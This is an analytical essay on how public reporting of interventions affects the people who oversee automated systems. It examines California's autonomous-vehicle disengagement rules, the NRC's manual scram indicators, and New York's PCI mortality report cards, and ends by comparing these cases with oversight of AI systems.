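The replacement is section 227.56. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must report each time a test driver took over "in response to" a system failure. The order defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The definition also covers situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

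Companies file monthly, even if they have nothing to report. They give the date, time and coordinates of each event and choose its cause from categories such as a software issue, weather or the actions of other road users. The department can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before an event. Companies must also report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer leave out a takeover because a simulation showed that the car would have driven safely without it.

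The duty began 120 days after the regulations took effect. If they took effect on the day of their approval, it began on 26 August 2026. The last annual disengagement reports covered driving up to 30 November 2025, which seems to leave almost nine months of test driving for which companies never had to submit a regular report of takeovers. This gap would make it harder to compare drivers' behaviour before and after the change.

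The two rules treat some common situations differently:

| What happens | Section 227.50 (old) | Section 227.56 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Report | Report, if the failure affects the driving |
| The driver takes over on a hunch and the car was working properly | Report only if safe operation required it | No report |
| The driver responds to a malfunction, but a simulation predicts no harm | Waymo's method could exclude it | Report |
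| The car malfunctions and the driver leaves it in autonomous mode | No report | No report, on the department's reading |
| The driver ends a planned test | No report | No report |

The new rule is clearly better for test drivers who take over on a hunch. An unnecessary takeover no longer adds to a published total, so companies have less reason to discourage it.

Malfunctions in which the driver doesn't intervene are more troubling. One sentence of section 227.56 requires companies to report "all" such failures, but the department's explanation limits this duty to failures that led a test driver to take over. If a car begins to drift, the company must file a report if the driver takes the wheel, but not if the driver waits and the car corrects itself. The new rule has therefore removed the reporting burden for takeovers based on unfounded suspicion but kept it for takeovers in response to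 real malfunctions. A driver often can't tell whether the car is really malfunctioning until after deciding whether to take over.

The company also has to decide whether a malfunction occurred. A dead camera clearly counts, but a car whose parts all work and which misjudges a gap in traffic is harder to classify. Engineers could call that degraded performance, or they could call it an ordinary limitation of the software and decide that the driver acted out of caution. If a driver takes over because the car feels wrong, and engineers later find a software fault, the company could argue that the driver was not responding to the fault. The new rule has probably made it less attractive to suppress takeovers, but it may have made it easier to relabel them.

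The SFMTA (2025) saw this problem while the rule was still in draft. It did "not necessarily oppose" replacing "disengagement", but thought the new term might be even worse because it appeared "entirely subjective". The department was relying on a reporting template, with a dictionary of data fields, to make the filings consistent. The agency asked to see this template and complained that the department seemed to intend it only for manufacturers.

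Other parts of the new rules depend less on the test driver. Companies must report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Sensors can identify these events without anyone deciding whether a human was right to act, though a driver who takes over early may prevent one. The SFMTA supported the idea but noted that virtually no roads in San Francisco except freeways have limits that high, so companies would file few reports from the city where they had done most of their automated driving.

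For cars without a driver, companies report *immobilizations*, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The definition again depends on a human's action. A car that sits in the road waiting for advice from a remote assistant might not qualify, and the SFMTA feared that such a wait could last 10, 20 or 30 minutes without being reported.

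### The case for keeping the old reports

The county's transportation authority (SFCTA), which is separate from the transit agency, wanted to keep and improve the measure. In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), it asked for disengagement rates as one of five minimum measures, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilizations. It wanted companies to report miles by place, type of road and time of day, because a disengagement on an empty highway means something different from one in city traffic. This would have addressed part of Vogt's complaint about easy routes. SFCTA also wanted the department to publish everything it received, and argued that companies had abused confidentiality claims.

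Consumer Watchdog had defended the reports for years. It objected to draft rules that did not require the reports once cars were in commercial service, arguing that "the public has a right to know when something goes wrong".

These are strong arguments for collecting the information, but the argument for attaching consequences to the rate is much weaker. The SFCTA wanted the department to set performance standards, including one for disengagements, and to be obliged to act against any company that failed to meet them. In the SFCTA's proposed permitting system, a company would move from testing with a driver to unrestricted commercial service partly by meeting a benchmark for disengagements. A cautious takeover, which could embarrass a company in the press under the old system, could now delay its business, so managers would have far more reason to care about what their drivers did.

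The companies that attacked the metric gained from its removal. They no longer face an annual ranking, and they have wide discretion over which takeovers to classify as involving a malfunction. Their criticism could still be right, and Koopman, who has often criticised the same companies, shared much of it. But their interest in the outcome makes the missing evidence more important. The companies hold the vehicle logs that could show whether drivers waited longer to take over as a reporting deadline approached, or took over sooner once the state stopped counting takeovers made on a hunch. The old rules never required them to release those logs, and the new rules require sensor data only when the department asks for it.

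## Manual shutdowns of nuclear reactors

California stopped counting human takeovers in 2026, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still counts a similar decision, the manual shutdown of a nuclear power reactor. A *scram* is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* explains that a scram can be automatic or manual. In an automatic scram, the protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement, such as the water level in a steam generator, passes a set limit. In a manual scram, someone in the control room shuts the reactor down without waiting for the protection system to act.

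The reactor operator, who can shut the reactor down manually, is the overseer here, and the utility that runs the plant files the reports. The automatic protection system is far simpler than an AI system. It also backs up the overseer, because it will often shut the reactor down if the overseer hesitates.

### How the indicator works

The NRC turns each reactor's scrams into a published score. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

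scram rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in those quarters) × 7,000

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours over the last four quarters and had three scrams has a rate of 3 ÷ 8,000 × 7,000, or about 2.6 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. A fourth scram, automatic or manual, would raise the rate to 3.5.

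That fourth scram would move the reactor from the NRC's green band to its white band, which starts above 3. The NRC set that threshold so that about 95% of plants would be green. A white rating can lead to additional inspection and follow-up of the plant's corrective actions. In 2025, five of 95 reactors were in the category that receives this extra oversight, for various reasons, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A rate above 6 puts a reactor in the yellow band, and a rate above 25 puts it in the red band. The NRC used risk models to set these two thresholds where the yearly chance of core damage would rise by about one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, respectively.

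Most reactors are well below the threshold for a white score. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running count built from NRC data, shows an average of 41 scrams a year over the last five full years, or fewer than one for every two reactors. An overseer at a typical plant can therefore order a scram without risking a white score. At a plant that has already had three in a year, the people in the control room probably know that another would bring one.

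A scram is expensive even if nobody publishes it. Reactors take about 11 days on average to return to 95% power, according to NukeWorker's figures. A 1,000-megawatt reactor could lose up to 264,000 megawatt-hours in that time, worth about $10 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, although some of the delay may be for repairs that the plant needed anyway. The cost of stepping in, *c* in the threshold formula, is therefore already large, so a small reporting penalty that would double the threshold for tapping the brakes of a test car would barely change the threshold for a scram. Utilities also have a strong reason to dislike scrams whether or not an indicator counts them.

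### The industry's warning in 1989

The worry that counting scrams would make people slower to order them is older than the present indicator. In September 1989 Zack Pate complained in a letter to the NRC about its use of scram counts. Pate was president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had created to assess its own plants. Taylor (1989) forwarded the letter and a draft reply to the agency's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*.

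INPO reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams. Where the NRC thought the rate was high, it typically stated or implied that the plant should reduce it. In one assessment from August 1989, the NRC compared 16 scrams at a two-reactor plant with seven in the previous period and judged that the utility's efforts to reduce scrams appeared "to have been ineffective".

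Pate feared that if staff came to see every scram as a black mark, they would hesitate over a necessary one, or technicians would calibrate equipment less cautiously. INPO published figures for automatic scrams but withheld those for manual scrams, to avoid making overseers more worried about ordering one. Pate also quoted Jerome Lederer, NASA's director of safety during the Apollo programme, on the early days of American air mail. Lederer blamed the deaths of many pilots on pressure from the post office, which had to prove to Congress that the service was reliable.

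The evidence from reactors was weaker. Pate reported in a letter that operators had been slow to order a manual scram in a number of events since early 1988, but conceded that the delays "cannot be directly attributed" to pressure from the NRC. He added that the NRC had emphasized scram trends at most of the plants concerned. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the NRC had mentioned scrams in three fifths of all the assessments that INPO reviewed. Most plants with slow operators would have had such a mention even if the mentions and the delays were unrelated.

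INPO also had a stake in the argument, because it had been developing its own indicators since 1980, including automatic scrams, and wanted the NRC to adopt them and stop work on others. Pate argued that the industry was improving without regulatory pressure, since automatic scrams per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. But utilities had set their own targets for that number, and a company's target can put as much pressure on control room operators as a regulator's. INPO tried to limit this pressure by discussing indicators mainly with senior executives.

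Pate's most concrete example was about maintenance. An NRC regional office had pressed one plant to reduce its backlog of repair orders, and plant staff became reluctant to request repairs. When an INPO team inspected the plant, an exceptionally large share of the faults it found were not in the repair system.

### The regulator's reply

The NRC (1989) answered on 27 October that it knew of no case in which a utility had acted unsafely because of its indicators. But it shared some of Pate's concern, and had left manual scrams out of its own scram indicator so that operators would not hesitate to order one. It refused to stop tracking and studying manual scrams.

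The NRC's best reason for paying attention to manual shutdowns, or scrams, came from the Salem plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, operators there manually scrammed a reactor because the water level in a steam generator was low. An investigation found that the automatic system had failed to shut the reactor down. It had also failed three days earlier, but operators had scrammed the reactor manually then too, which obscured the failure, and nobody had reviewed that event closely enough to notice. If the NRC had ignored manual scrams, it might have missed a serious fault in the automatic shutdown system.

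The NRC also pointed out that a plant can manipulate a count that includes only automatic scrams. Operators who see an automatic scram coming can order a manual one first, which keeps the event out of the count even though the underlying problem is the same. This relabelling is unusually harmless, since the reactor shuts down slightly sooner. The NRC had seen only one possible instance of it.

Pate had objected to pressure from the regulator, and the NRC replied that the industry also applied a lot of pressure. An industry training academy's magazine had recently run a cover article, "Stopping Scrams", about a plant whose scram reduction programme had won an award. The NRC asked INPO to report any utility that was managing its numbers at the expense of safety.

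The NRC's own findings on maintenance supported Pate. Its staff had concluded that plants were manipulating measures such as the repair backlog, especially where they had goals and could compare themselves with the rest of the industry. By 1989, both sides had found that reporting pressure was distorting records at nuclear plants, but neither had shown that it had delayed a scram.

### Manual scrams enter the count

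In April 2000 the NRC introduced its present system of colour-coded scores and reversed its position, counting manual and automatic scrams together. In his written vote, collected in the NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), Commissioner Merrifield recalled that the NRC's staff, the industry's trade association and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had all agreed that the two kinds of scram did not differ in risk.

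On 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the system was due to start, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), changed its position and asked the NRC to leave out manual scrams so that operators would have no disincentive to order them. Chairman Meserve noted that the NEI's representative had not mentioned the problem at a public meeting a few days earlier. Merrifield had raised the subject with many plant managers over the previous year and had heard no such concern. This is some evidence that the problem was not serious, although few managers would tell a visiting commissioner that their crews might put a score ahead of safety.

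All five commissioners voted to start on time and review the indicator afterwards. Commissioner Diaz wanted the NRC to concentrate on why an operator had scrammed a reactor and to avoid restricting safety actions "by just the counting of manual scrams". None of the commissioners mentioned in their votes that the NRC had excluded manual scrams in 1989 for the same reason the NEI was now giving.

The new count discourages a manual scram more when the reactor is less likely to scram automatically if the overseer waits. Let *a* be the probability that an automatic scram would follow, and *r* the penalty for each scram that counts. A manual scram carries a penalty of *r*, while waiting carries an average penalty of *a* × *r*, because the automatic scram would count too. The extra penalty for acting is therefore *r* × (1 − *a*). If an automatic scram is 90% likely, waiting reduces the average penalty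 by only a tenth of *r*. If it is 10% likely, the reduction is nine tenths of *r*. The combined count therefore most discourages precautionary scrams, which an overseer orders when the trouble might still pass.

Under an automatic-only count, a manual scram carries no penalty and waiting still carries a penalty of *a* × *r*, so the overseer has a reason to act early. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, uses a count of this kind. Its data sheet for utilities, *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*, covers only unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours.

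### A replacement that changed the wording

The review began immediately. At a public meeting that April, a task force warned that the count might lead an operator to hold off on ordering a manual scram "to avoid exceeding a performance threshold", and proposed counting "unplanned plant shutdowns" instead (Spector, 2000, *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*).

*RIS 00-021* (2000) describes the version that the NRC agreed to test. That version replaced "scram" with "unplanned reactor shutdown", which meant any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by any method, that took no more than 15 minutes once operators or equipment began to slow the reaction. A shutdown would still be counted if an overseer pressed the scram button. The time limit may even have tempted crews to shut reactors down more slowly, since a shutdown that took 20 minutes would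 not have been counted.

Utilities volunteered 21 reactors for a six-month trial starting in October 2000. The NRC (2002) reported that the volunteers had logged the same eight scrams under both definitions. NRC staff then applied the new definition to all 92 scrams the industry had reported in 2000, before the trial, and found that utilities would probably not have reported 13 of them. A simple clarification of the definition would have made six of the 13 reportable. The working group of NRC and industry representatives tried to write one that covered the other seven, but failed.

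In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the old indicator. It had found that the replacement would miss some events and did not resolve the concern that operators might avoid a manual scram to protect a score.

The NRC reached that second finding by reasoning about the definition. The trial could not have measured a change in behaviour, because the NRC kept assessing the volunteers with the old indicator, so their crews had the same incentive as before. Eight scrams were also too few to reveal a difference. The NRC was right that renaming the same event removes no disincentive, but nobody had established how strong the disincentive was.

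There was a similar argument about another indicator, which counted unplanned power changes of more than 20%. It included only changes that a plant began within 72 hours of discovering a problem, and the NRC feared that plants would keep running with a fault for three days so that the change would not count. This time the industry was sceptical. Its paper, attached to the minutes in Spector (2000), *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000*, reported "no firm evidence" that plants were managing the indicator and recommended leaving it unchanged. Each side seems to have asked for more proof when the indicator in question was one it wanted to keep.

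### The 2026 proposal

The scram rate still combines manual and automatic scrams. The current dispute is about a companion indicator, *unplanned scrams with complications*, which counts scrams where something else went wrong, such as a loss of the main water supply to the steam generators. A reactor enters the white band after its second such scram in four quarters.

In April 2026 the NEI asked the NRC to abolish that companion indicator. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues mainly that the indicator is redundant, because the scram rate already includes every one of these events and NRC inspectors follow up all unplanned scrams. The criteria are also unclear, especially for newer designs with different safety systems. Four of the eight formal requests for clarification that the NRC had received about its indicators since 2022 concerned this one. Riti adds that the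 threshold has no basis in calculated risk and that Congress and the White House have told the NRC to cut duplicate work.

Riti mentions the old worry about operators' decisions only when explaining why the NRC replaced an earlier version of the indicator in 2007, and does not argue that the present version makes anyone hesitate. Riti argues that the complications indicator is dispensable partly because the scram rate "already counts all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic", which is the practice that the NEI opposed in 2000. As a side effect, abolishing the complications indicator would remove a second penalty for manual scrams in difficult conditions.

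### Have manual scrams become rarer?

If the combined count made overseers hold back, the manual share of all scrams should fall, because some manual scrams would become automatic and others would not happen. Three sets of figures give a rough picture. Eisenhut's *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* gives averages per plant, Spector's April papers include totals for the two years before the combined count, and NukeWorker covers recent years.

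| Period | Automatic scrams | Manual scrams | Manual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 (average per plant) | 5.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
| 1998–1999 (total) | 111 | 67 | 38% |
| January 2011 to 10 November 2026 (total) | 464 | 315 | 40% |

The manual share of scrams rose steeply before 2000, mainly because automatic scrams fell much faster than manual ones. Utilities were probably fixing the equipment faults and false signals that caused automatic scrams. Operators may also have been ordering manual scrams just ahead of automatic ones, as the NRC had feared, but that cannot be the main explanation, because manual scrams also became rarer. They fell from 0.9 per plant to about a third of one, assuming roughly 100 reactors.

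Manual scrams as a share of all scrams hardly changed after 2000. Manual scrams fell by around 41%, from about 34 a year in 1998–1999 to 20 a year since 2011, while automatic scrams fell by around 47%. A strong deterrent aimed at manual scrams should have made them fall more than automatic scrams.

These figures make large-scale suppression unlikely, but they can't rule out a small amount. Suppose that overseers had hesitated twice a year since 2011, and that the protection system had then shut the reactor down each time. Without the hesitation, the manual share would have been about 44.5% instead of 40%, and no one could tell from the totals whether hesitation had lowered it. Two late scrams a year would matter a good deal if one came during a serious accident. The comparison also skips the decade after the rule changed, and the NRC warns that scram counts built from its event reports may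 not match those utilities report for the indicator.

### What protects the decision to scram

Nuclear overseers have several safeguards that most supervisors of AI systems lack. Plants have written procedures for abnormal conditions, some of which call for a shutdown (a scram). An overseer who follows one can cite it if anyone later calls the scram unnecessary, though a procedure protects someone acting on a hunch less. The reporting rules also exempt routine scrams. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-02 Revision 6* (2009) does not count a manual scram if the reactor is at 35% power or less and the crew is following a normal operating procedure.

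The NRC also looks for missed interventions. Its 1989 reply said that reviews of manual scrams check whether operators acted promptly when conditions called for it. Diaz wrote in 2000 that the agency would consider safety actions "or lack thereof" when it judged a plant. An operator who waits too long therefore risks criticism even if the reactor is unharmed.

Crews also take an annual operating test in a simulator. Under a draft rule in Spector's June papers, a training programme would receive a white finding if more than a third of its crews failed the test. A simulator test like the one suggested earlier for drivers could have compared crews at plants with no recent scrams to crews at plants one scram short of a white score. This could have supplied the evidence that the 2000 trial lacked.

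## Heart procedures under public report cards

Hospitals record every patient who arrives with a heart attack, whether or not a doctor operates, so researchers can count the patients who had no operation. Scram totals include only the shutdowns that happened, not the times an overseer held back. Heart medicine is therefore a good place to test whether publishing results changes the decision to act.

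*Percutaneous coronary intervention* (PCI), also known as angioplasty or stenting, is a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. A doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the blockage, opens it with a balloon and usually props the artery open with a small metal tube. During a heart attack this can save the patient's life, though some patients die anyway.

New York began publishing death rates after percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) in the first half of the 1990s. By 2012 Massachusetts and Pennsylvania also had mandatory reporting, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012). New York's annual reports cover individual doctors as well as hospitals, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, has advertised its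 24th consecutive year of top ratings and named a doctor whose patients had significantly lower death rates.

When a patient dies, the death enters the doctor's published record if the doctor performed PCI, but not if the doctor decided against it. If 60 of 100 gravely ill patients would die without the procedure and 45 would die with it, treating them all would save 15 lives but put 45 deaths on the doctor's record. Treating none of them would add no deaths to the record, but 15 more patients would die.

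A small group of patients accounts for much of a doctor's death rate. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (Moroni, Seth and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,163 deaths in Michigan, which has no public reporting. Patients in *cardiogenic shock*, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to the body, made up about 2% of PCI patients but 48% of these deaths. The study's figures imply that about 26% of shock patients died, compared with 0.7% of everyone else, so one shock patient adds as many expected deaths to a doctor's record as nearly 40 other patients.

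### Fewer procedures in reporting states

Older studies of public reporting relied on registries of patients who had percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), which omit anyone a doctor considered for the procedure and turned down. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, avoided this problem by using admission records for 97,802 heart attack patients with Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

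In 2010, 37.7% of these patients had PCI in the three reporting states, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states without reporting. After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of having PCI (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) were 18% lower in the reporting states (odds ratio 0.82).

The gap was wider for some of the sickest patients. Among those with a STEMI, a severe heart attack for which PCI has well-established benefits, the rates were 61.8% and 68.0%, with an odds ratio of 0.73. Among those in cardiogenic shock or cardiac arrest, the rates were 41.5% and 46.7%, with an odds ratio of 0.79.

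States differ in many ways besides their reporting rules, so Joynt and colleagues also looked at Massachusetts before and after it introduced reporting in 2005. Before reporting, its PCI rate was 40.6%, close to the 41.8% in non-reporting states. Afterwards, the rate was 41.1% in Massachusetts and 45.6% in the non-reporting states. The gap grew because PCI use rose in the non-reporting states and barely changed in Massachusetts.

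The pattern among patients in shock or cardiac arrest is harder to interpret. Massachusetts hospitals treated 44.2% of them before reporting and 43.9% after it, while the share in the other states rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. Reporting may have prevented a similar rise in Massachusetts, or the other states may have caught up with a state that was already treating these patients more readily.

Diagnostic catheterization, in which a doctor examines the arteries before deciding whether to open them, showed a similar gap. Its use fell from 59.7% to 59% of patients in Massachusetts and rose from 63.2% to 67% elsewhere, according to Cardiovascular Business' *PCI use drops in states with public reporting*. Joynt and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors had ruled out some procedures before seeing the arteries.

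### Whether more patients died

Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths between states with public reporting and states without it. But STEMI patients, who had the largest drop in procedures, had 35% higher odds of dying in the reporting states. Joynt said in *Public reporting reduces PCI rates in AMI patients* that the two findings fit together clinically, but warned that the numbers were small and that subgroup results are hard to interpret.

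Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, studied 84,121 heart attack patients from 2005 to 2011. They found almost the same shortfall in PCI in the reporting states (odds ratio 0.81, or 0.58 for patients in shock or cardiac arrest), but they also found that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% higher in those states.

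Joynt co-authored both studies, which differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement. The 2012 study covered Medicare patients, whose median age was 80, and Joynt suspected that medicine could often do little for people of that age in shock. Waldo and colleagues left out Pennsylvania and did not limit their sample to Medicare patients, so it included younger people who may have had more to lose from a missed procedure.

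The two teams also counted deaths differently. Joynt and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days, while Waldo and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, which depend partly on how long patients stay. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) used the same national database and years to study patients in shock. Their median stay was 12 days in New York and Massachusetts and nine in the non-reporting states. A patient who died on the eleventh day might therefore count as a hospital death in New York but not in Vermont, where they might already have gone to a nursing home. This could account for some of the 21%.

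Waldo and colleagues also split patients by treatment. In reporting states, patients who had PCI had 29% lower odds of dying than PCI patients elsewhere, and those who did not have it had 30% higher odds than their counterparts. The lower odds among PCI patients could reflect better care, but doctors would get the same result by turning away their riskiest candidates. Turning patients away can't raise the total number of deaths unless some of them needed the treatment. The remaining possibility is that patients in New York and Massachusetts were sicker in ways the hospital data didn't capture.

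The two studies together are good evidence that doctors in reporting states perform fewer procedures on heart attack patients. The evidence that patients die as a result is weaker, and is most convincing for STEMI.

### Why risk adjustment did not reassure doctors

States that publish these figures know that some doctors treat sicker patients than others, and they use *risk adjustment* to compensate. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age, kidney function and whether the patient is in shock. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect from an average doctor with the same patients. The usual formula is:

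risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Suppose a doctor has treated 200 patients, with two expected deaths and two actual ones. The next patient is in shock, with a predicted risk of death of 26%, so treating her raises the expected number to 2.26. If she lives, the doctor has 12% fewer deaths than expected. If she dies, the doctor has 33% more. These outcomes balance out on average, so with a perfect risk model there is no average penalty for treating her, but the doctor can still avoid the risk of a worse record by declining.

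The model also has to estimate her risk correctly. If her true risk is 50% because of something the model leaves out, such as how long she was unconscious, the doctor can expect 11% more deaths than predicted. In a study by Moroni and colleagues, reviewers judged that about 90% of the deaths in Michigan were unpreventable or only slightly preventable, and that complications of the procedure contributed to just 20%, so an unadjusted death rate mostly measures how ill the patients were.

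Chance also affects a doctor's death rate. A doctor who performs 100 procedures a year at Michigan's average death rate of 1.5% should expect one or two deaths, but about 6% of such doctors would have four or more in a given year through bad luck alone.

New York data suggest that the fear that treating shock patients will hurt a doctor's ratings is exaggerated for most doctors but reasonable for a few. Researchers recalculated the state's ratings for 2009 to 2013, first including all shock patients and then excluding them all. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) reported that doctors' adjusted rates under these alternatives had a correlation of 0.99 with the official ones. But when the researchers compared two ways of excluding shock patients, 10% to 15% of the doctors rated unusually good or bad under one method were not under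 the other. In an accompanying editorial, the cardiologists Frederic Resnic and Arjun Majithia wrote that many of their colleagues feared being wrongly labeled poor performers, which could damage their careers.

Risk adjustment also lets doctors look better without saving more patients, because recording more illnesses for each patient increases the number of expected deaths. Mauro Moscucci, a cardiologist, raised this possibility in an editorial on the 2012 study. It might help explain why published results can improve while deaths among heart attack patients as a whole do not fall.

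### New York leaves out patients in shock

In 2006 New York began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its report cards, at first as a trial and from 2008 permanently, because of concern that doctors were withholding treatment to avoid risk. Researchers could then study a change in the penalty for one group of cases while other places carried on as before, which they could not do with the scram count.

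James McCabe, Robert Yeh and colleagues compared New York with California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey, using records of 45,977 heart attack patients in shock from 2002 to 2012. Healio reported the results in *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). Adjusted for patient differences, the likelihood of having PCI rose by 28% in relative terms in New York after the reporting standards changed, and by 9% in the comparison states. The risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and by 9% in the other states.

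These results fit the theory that publication had deterred doctors from performing PCI, but the fall in deaths looks too large for the extra procedures to explain. Suppose that before the change, half of New York's shock patients died, which is close to the share Joynt has cited for older patients, and 31% had PCI. On those assumptions, New York gained about six procedures per 100 patients and avoided seven or eight deaths compared with the trend in the other states, so each extra procedure would have had to save more than one life on average.

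Other improvements in care, including more bypass operations, may have made up the difference. Doctors may also have started recording shock in milder cases, since the diagnosis could now exclude a death from the published figures. Adding those milder cases would have lowered the group's death rate even if nobody received better treatment.

Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, give another reason for caution. They matched similar heart attack patients in shock from New York and Michigan, 2,126 in all, and compared how many had PCI:

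| Period | New York's rule on shock patients | New York | Michigan | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | Included in published figures | 31.1% | 41.2% | 10.1 |
| 2006–2007 | Excluded on trial | 39.8% | 52.6% | 12.8 |
| 2008–2011 | Excluded permanently | 40.7% | 57.8% | 17.1 |

New York was further behind after the change than before. Between the first two periods, the rate rose by 28% in relative terms in both states, although Michigan had no published figures from which to exclude anyone. On this comparison, the new rule might have had no effect. The sample is small and McCabe's much larger study deserves more weight, but the two studies disagree, so it is hard to say how much of New York's increase came from the exclusion.

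In Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY despite change* (2016), Bangalore attributed the remaining gap less to an old stigma than to New York's strict definition of shock. Doctors had to establish shock before they began the procedure. Singh and colleagues add that the exclusion covered only "refractory" shock, which persists despite treatment. Reviewers could decide afterwards that a case had not qualified, so a doctor at the bedside couldn't be sure that a death would stay out of the figures.

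A second exclusion seems to have had no effect. In 2010 New York began leaving some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest out of its public reports. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, studied 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. Patients in New York were 21% less likely to have PCI than those in the other states before the change and 18% less likely after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Death rates also changed similarly in New York and the other states.

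The exclusion may have been too narrow to reassure anyone. New York's doctors may also be more conservative for reasons unrelated to reporting. These studies can't show whether either explanation is right, because their data begin in 2002 or 2003, roughly a decade after New York started publishing.

New York later went further and removed all emergency PCI cases from doctors' individual reports, starting with the 2018 to 2021 report. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* attributes the decision to concern that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and that records exaggerated how ill patients were. Hospitals' figures still include emergency cases, so some pressure remains, but it is no longer tied to individual doctors' published results.

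More recent figures are encouraging. Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied STEMI patients in shock at 11 New York hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors treated 87% of them invasively. When they didn't, the most common reasons they gave were uncertainty about brain damage, the wishes of the patient or family, and other illnesses. Adi and colleagues suspect that risk aversion still plays a part. Medical notes are unlikely to show it, since few doctors would write down that they were protecting their statistics.

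### The case for report cards

Dehmer (2019), in *Death to Mortality as a Reported Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Quality Metric*, traces the hope behind public reporting to Florence Nightingale, who published death rates at British military hospitals so that the worst would improve. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, reviewed 27 studies from various branches of medicine and found mostly positive effects. When they pooled ten of the studies, public reporting was associated with a 15% lower risk of death, though results varied widely between studies. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, describe the improvements in heart and chest surgery as modest.

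The best-known success of public report cards is New York's program for bypass surgery, which came before its report cards for PCI. Between 1987 and 1992, death rates within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationwide. The hospitals with the worst records improved most. They may have been correcting real problems, but hospitals that had merely been unlucky would also have improved.

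Studies that count deaths only among treated patients may overstate the benefit of public reporting. In the figures from Moroni and colleagues, Michigan's death rate would have fallen by almost half if doctors had refused PCI to everyone in shock, even with no improvement in care. An earlier comparison in the review by Campanella and colleagues suggests that patient selection can create a difference of this size. From 1998 to 2000, 0.83% of PCI patients died in hospital in New York and 1.54% in Michigan, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

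Ontario first sent hospitals confidential reports on their bypass results and later published them. Adjusted death rates fell by 29% between the period with no reports and the confidential period, but did not fall further once the reports became public. Easy improvements may have run out by then, but the result suggests that hospitals can learn from their figures even if the figures aren't published.

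A lower procedure rate may also be beneficial, because some patients are too ill for PCI to help and others don't need it. Joynt and colleagues acknowledged that doctors in reporting states might have skipped futile procedures, and that their data could not distinguish futile procedures from useful ones. In Michigan, reviewers rated PCI as "rarely appropriate" in 30% of the preventable deaths, so more restraint would have spared some patients. Futility is a less convincing explanation for the gap among STEMI patients, most of whom stand to benefit from PCI.

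### How far the comparison with AI oversight holds

Under both report cards for doctors and reporting mandates for AI overseers, the public sees only one kind of error. Report cards omit deaths among untreated patients, much as California's old reports omitted missed interventions. Doctors can therefore protect their records by declining to treat, and overseers by not intervening, whatever the effect on the patient or pedestrian.

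But report cards publish outcomes, whereas a takeover count publishes the interventions themselves. Each successful PCI improves a doctor's average, so report cards discourage only the procedures that might end in death, and may even encourage easy ones. A takeover counts against a company even when it goes perfectly. In the threshold formula, the driver faces the full reporting penalty *r* at every intervention, while the doctor faces *r* multiplied by the chance that the patient dies, before any risk adjustment. That chance is under 1% for most PCI patients, so a takeover count could discourage a much wider range of interventions than a report card does.

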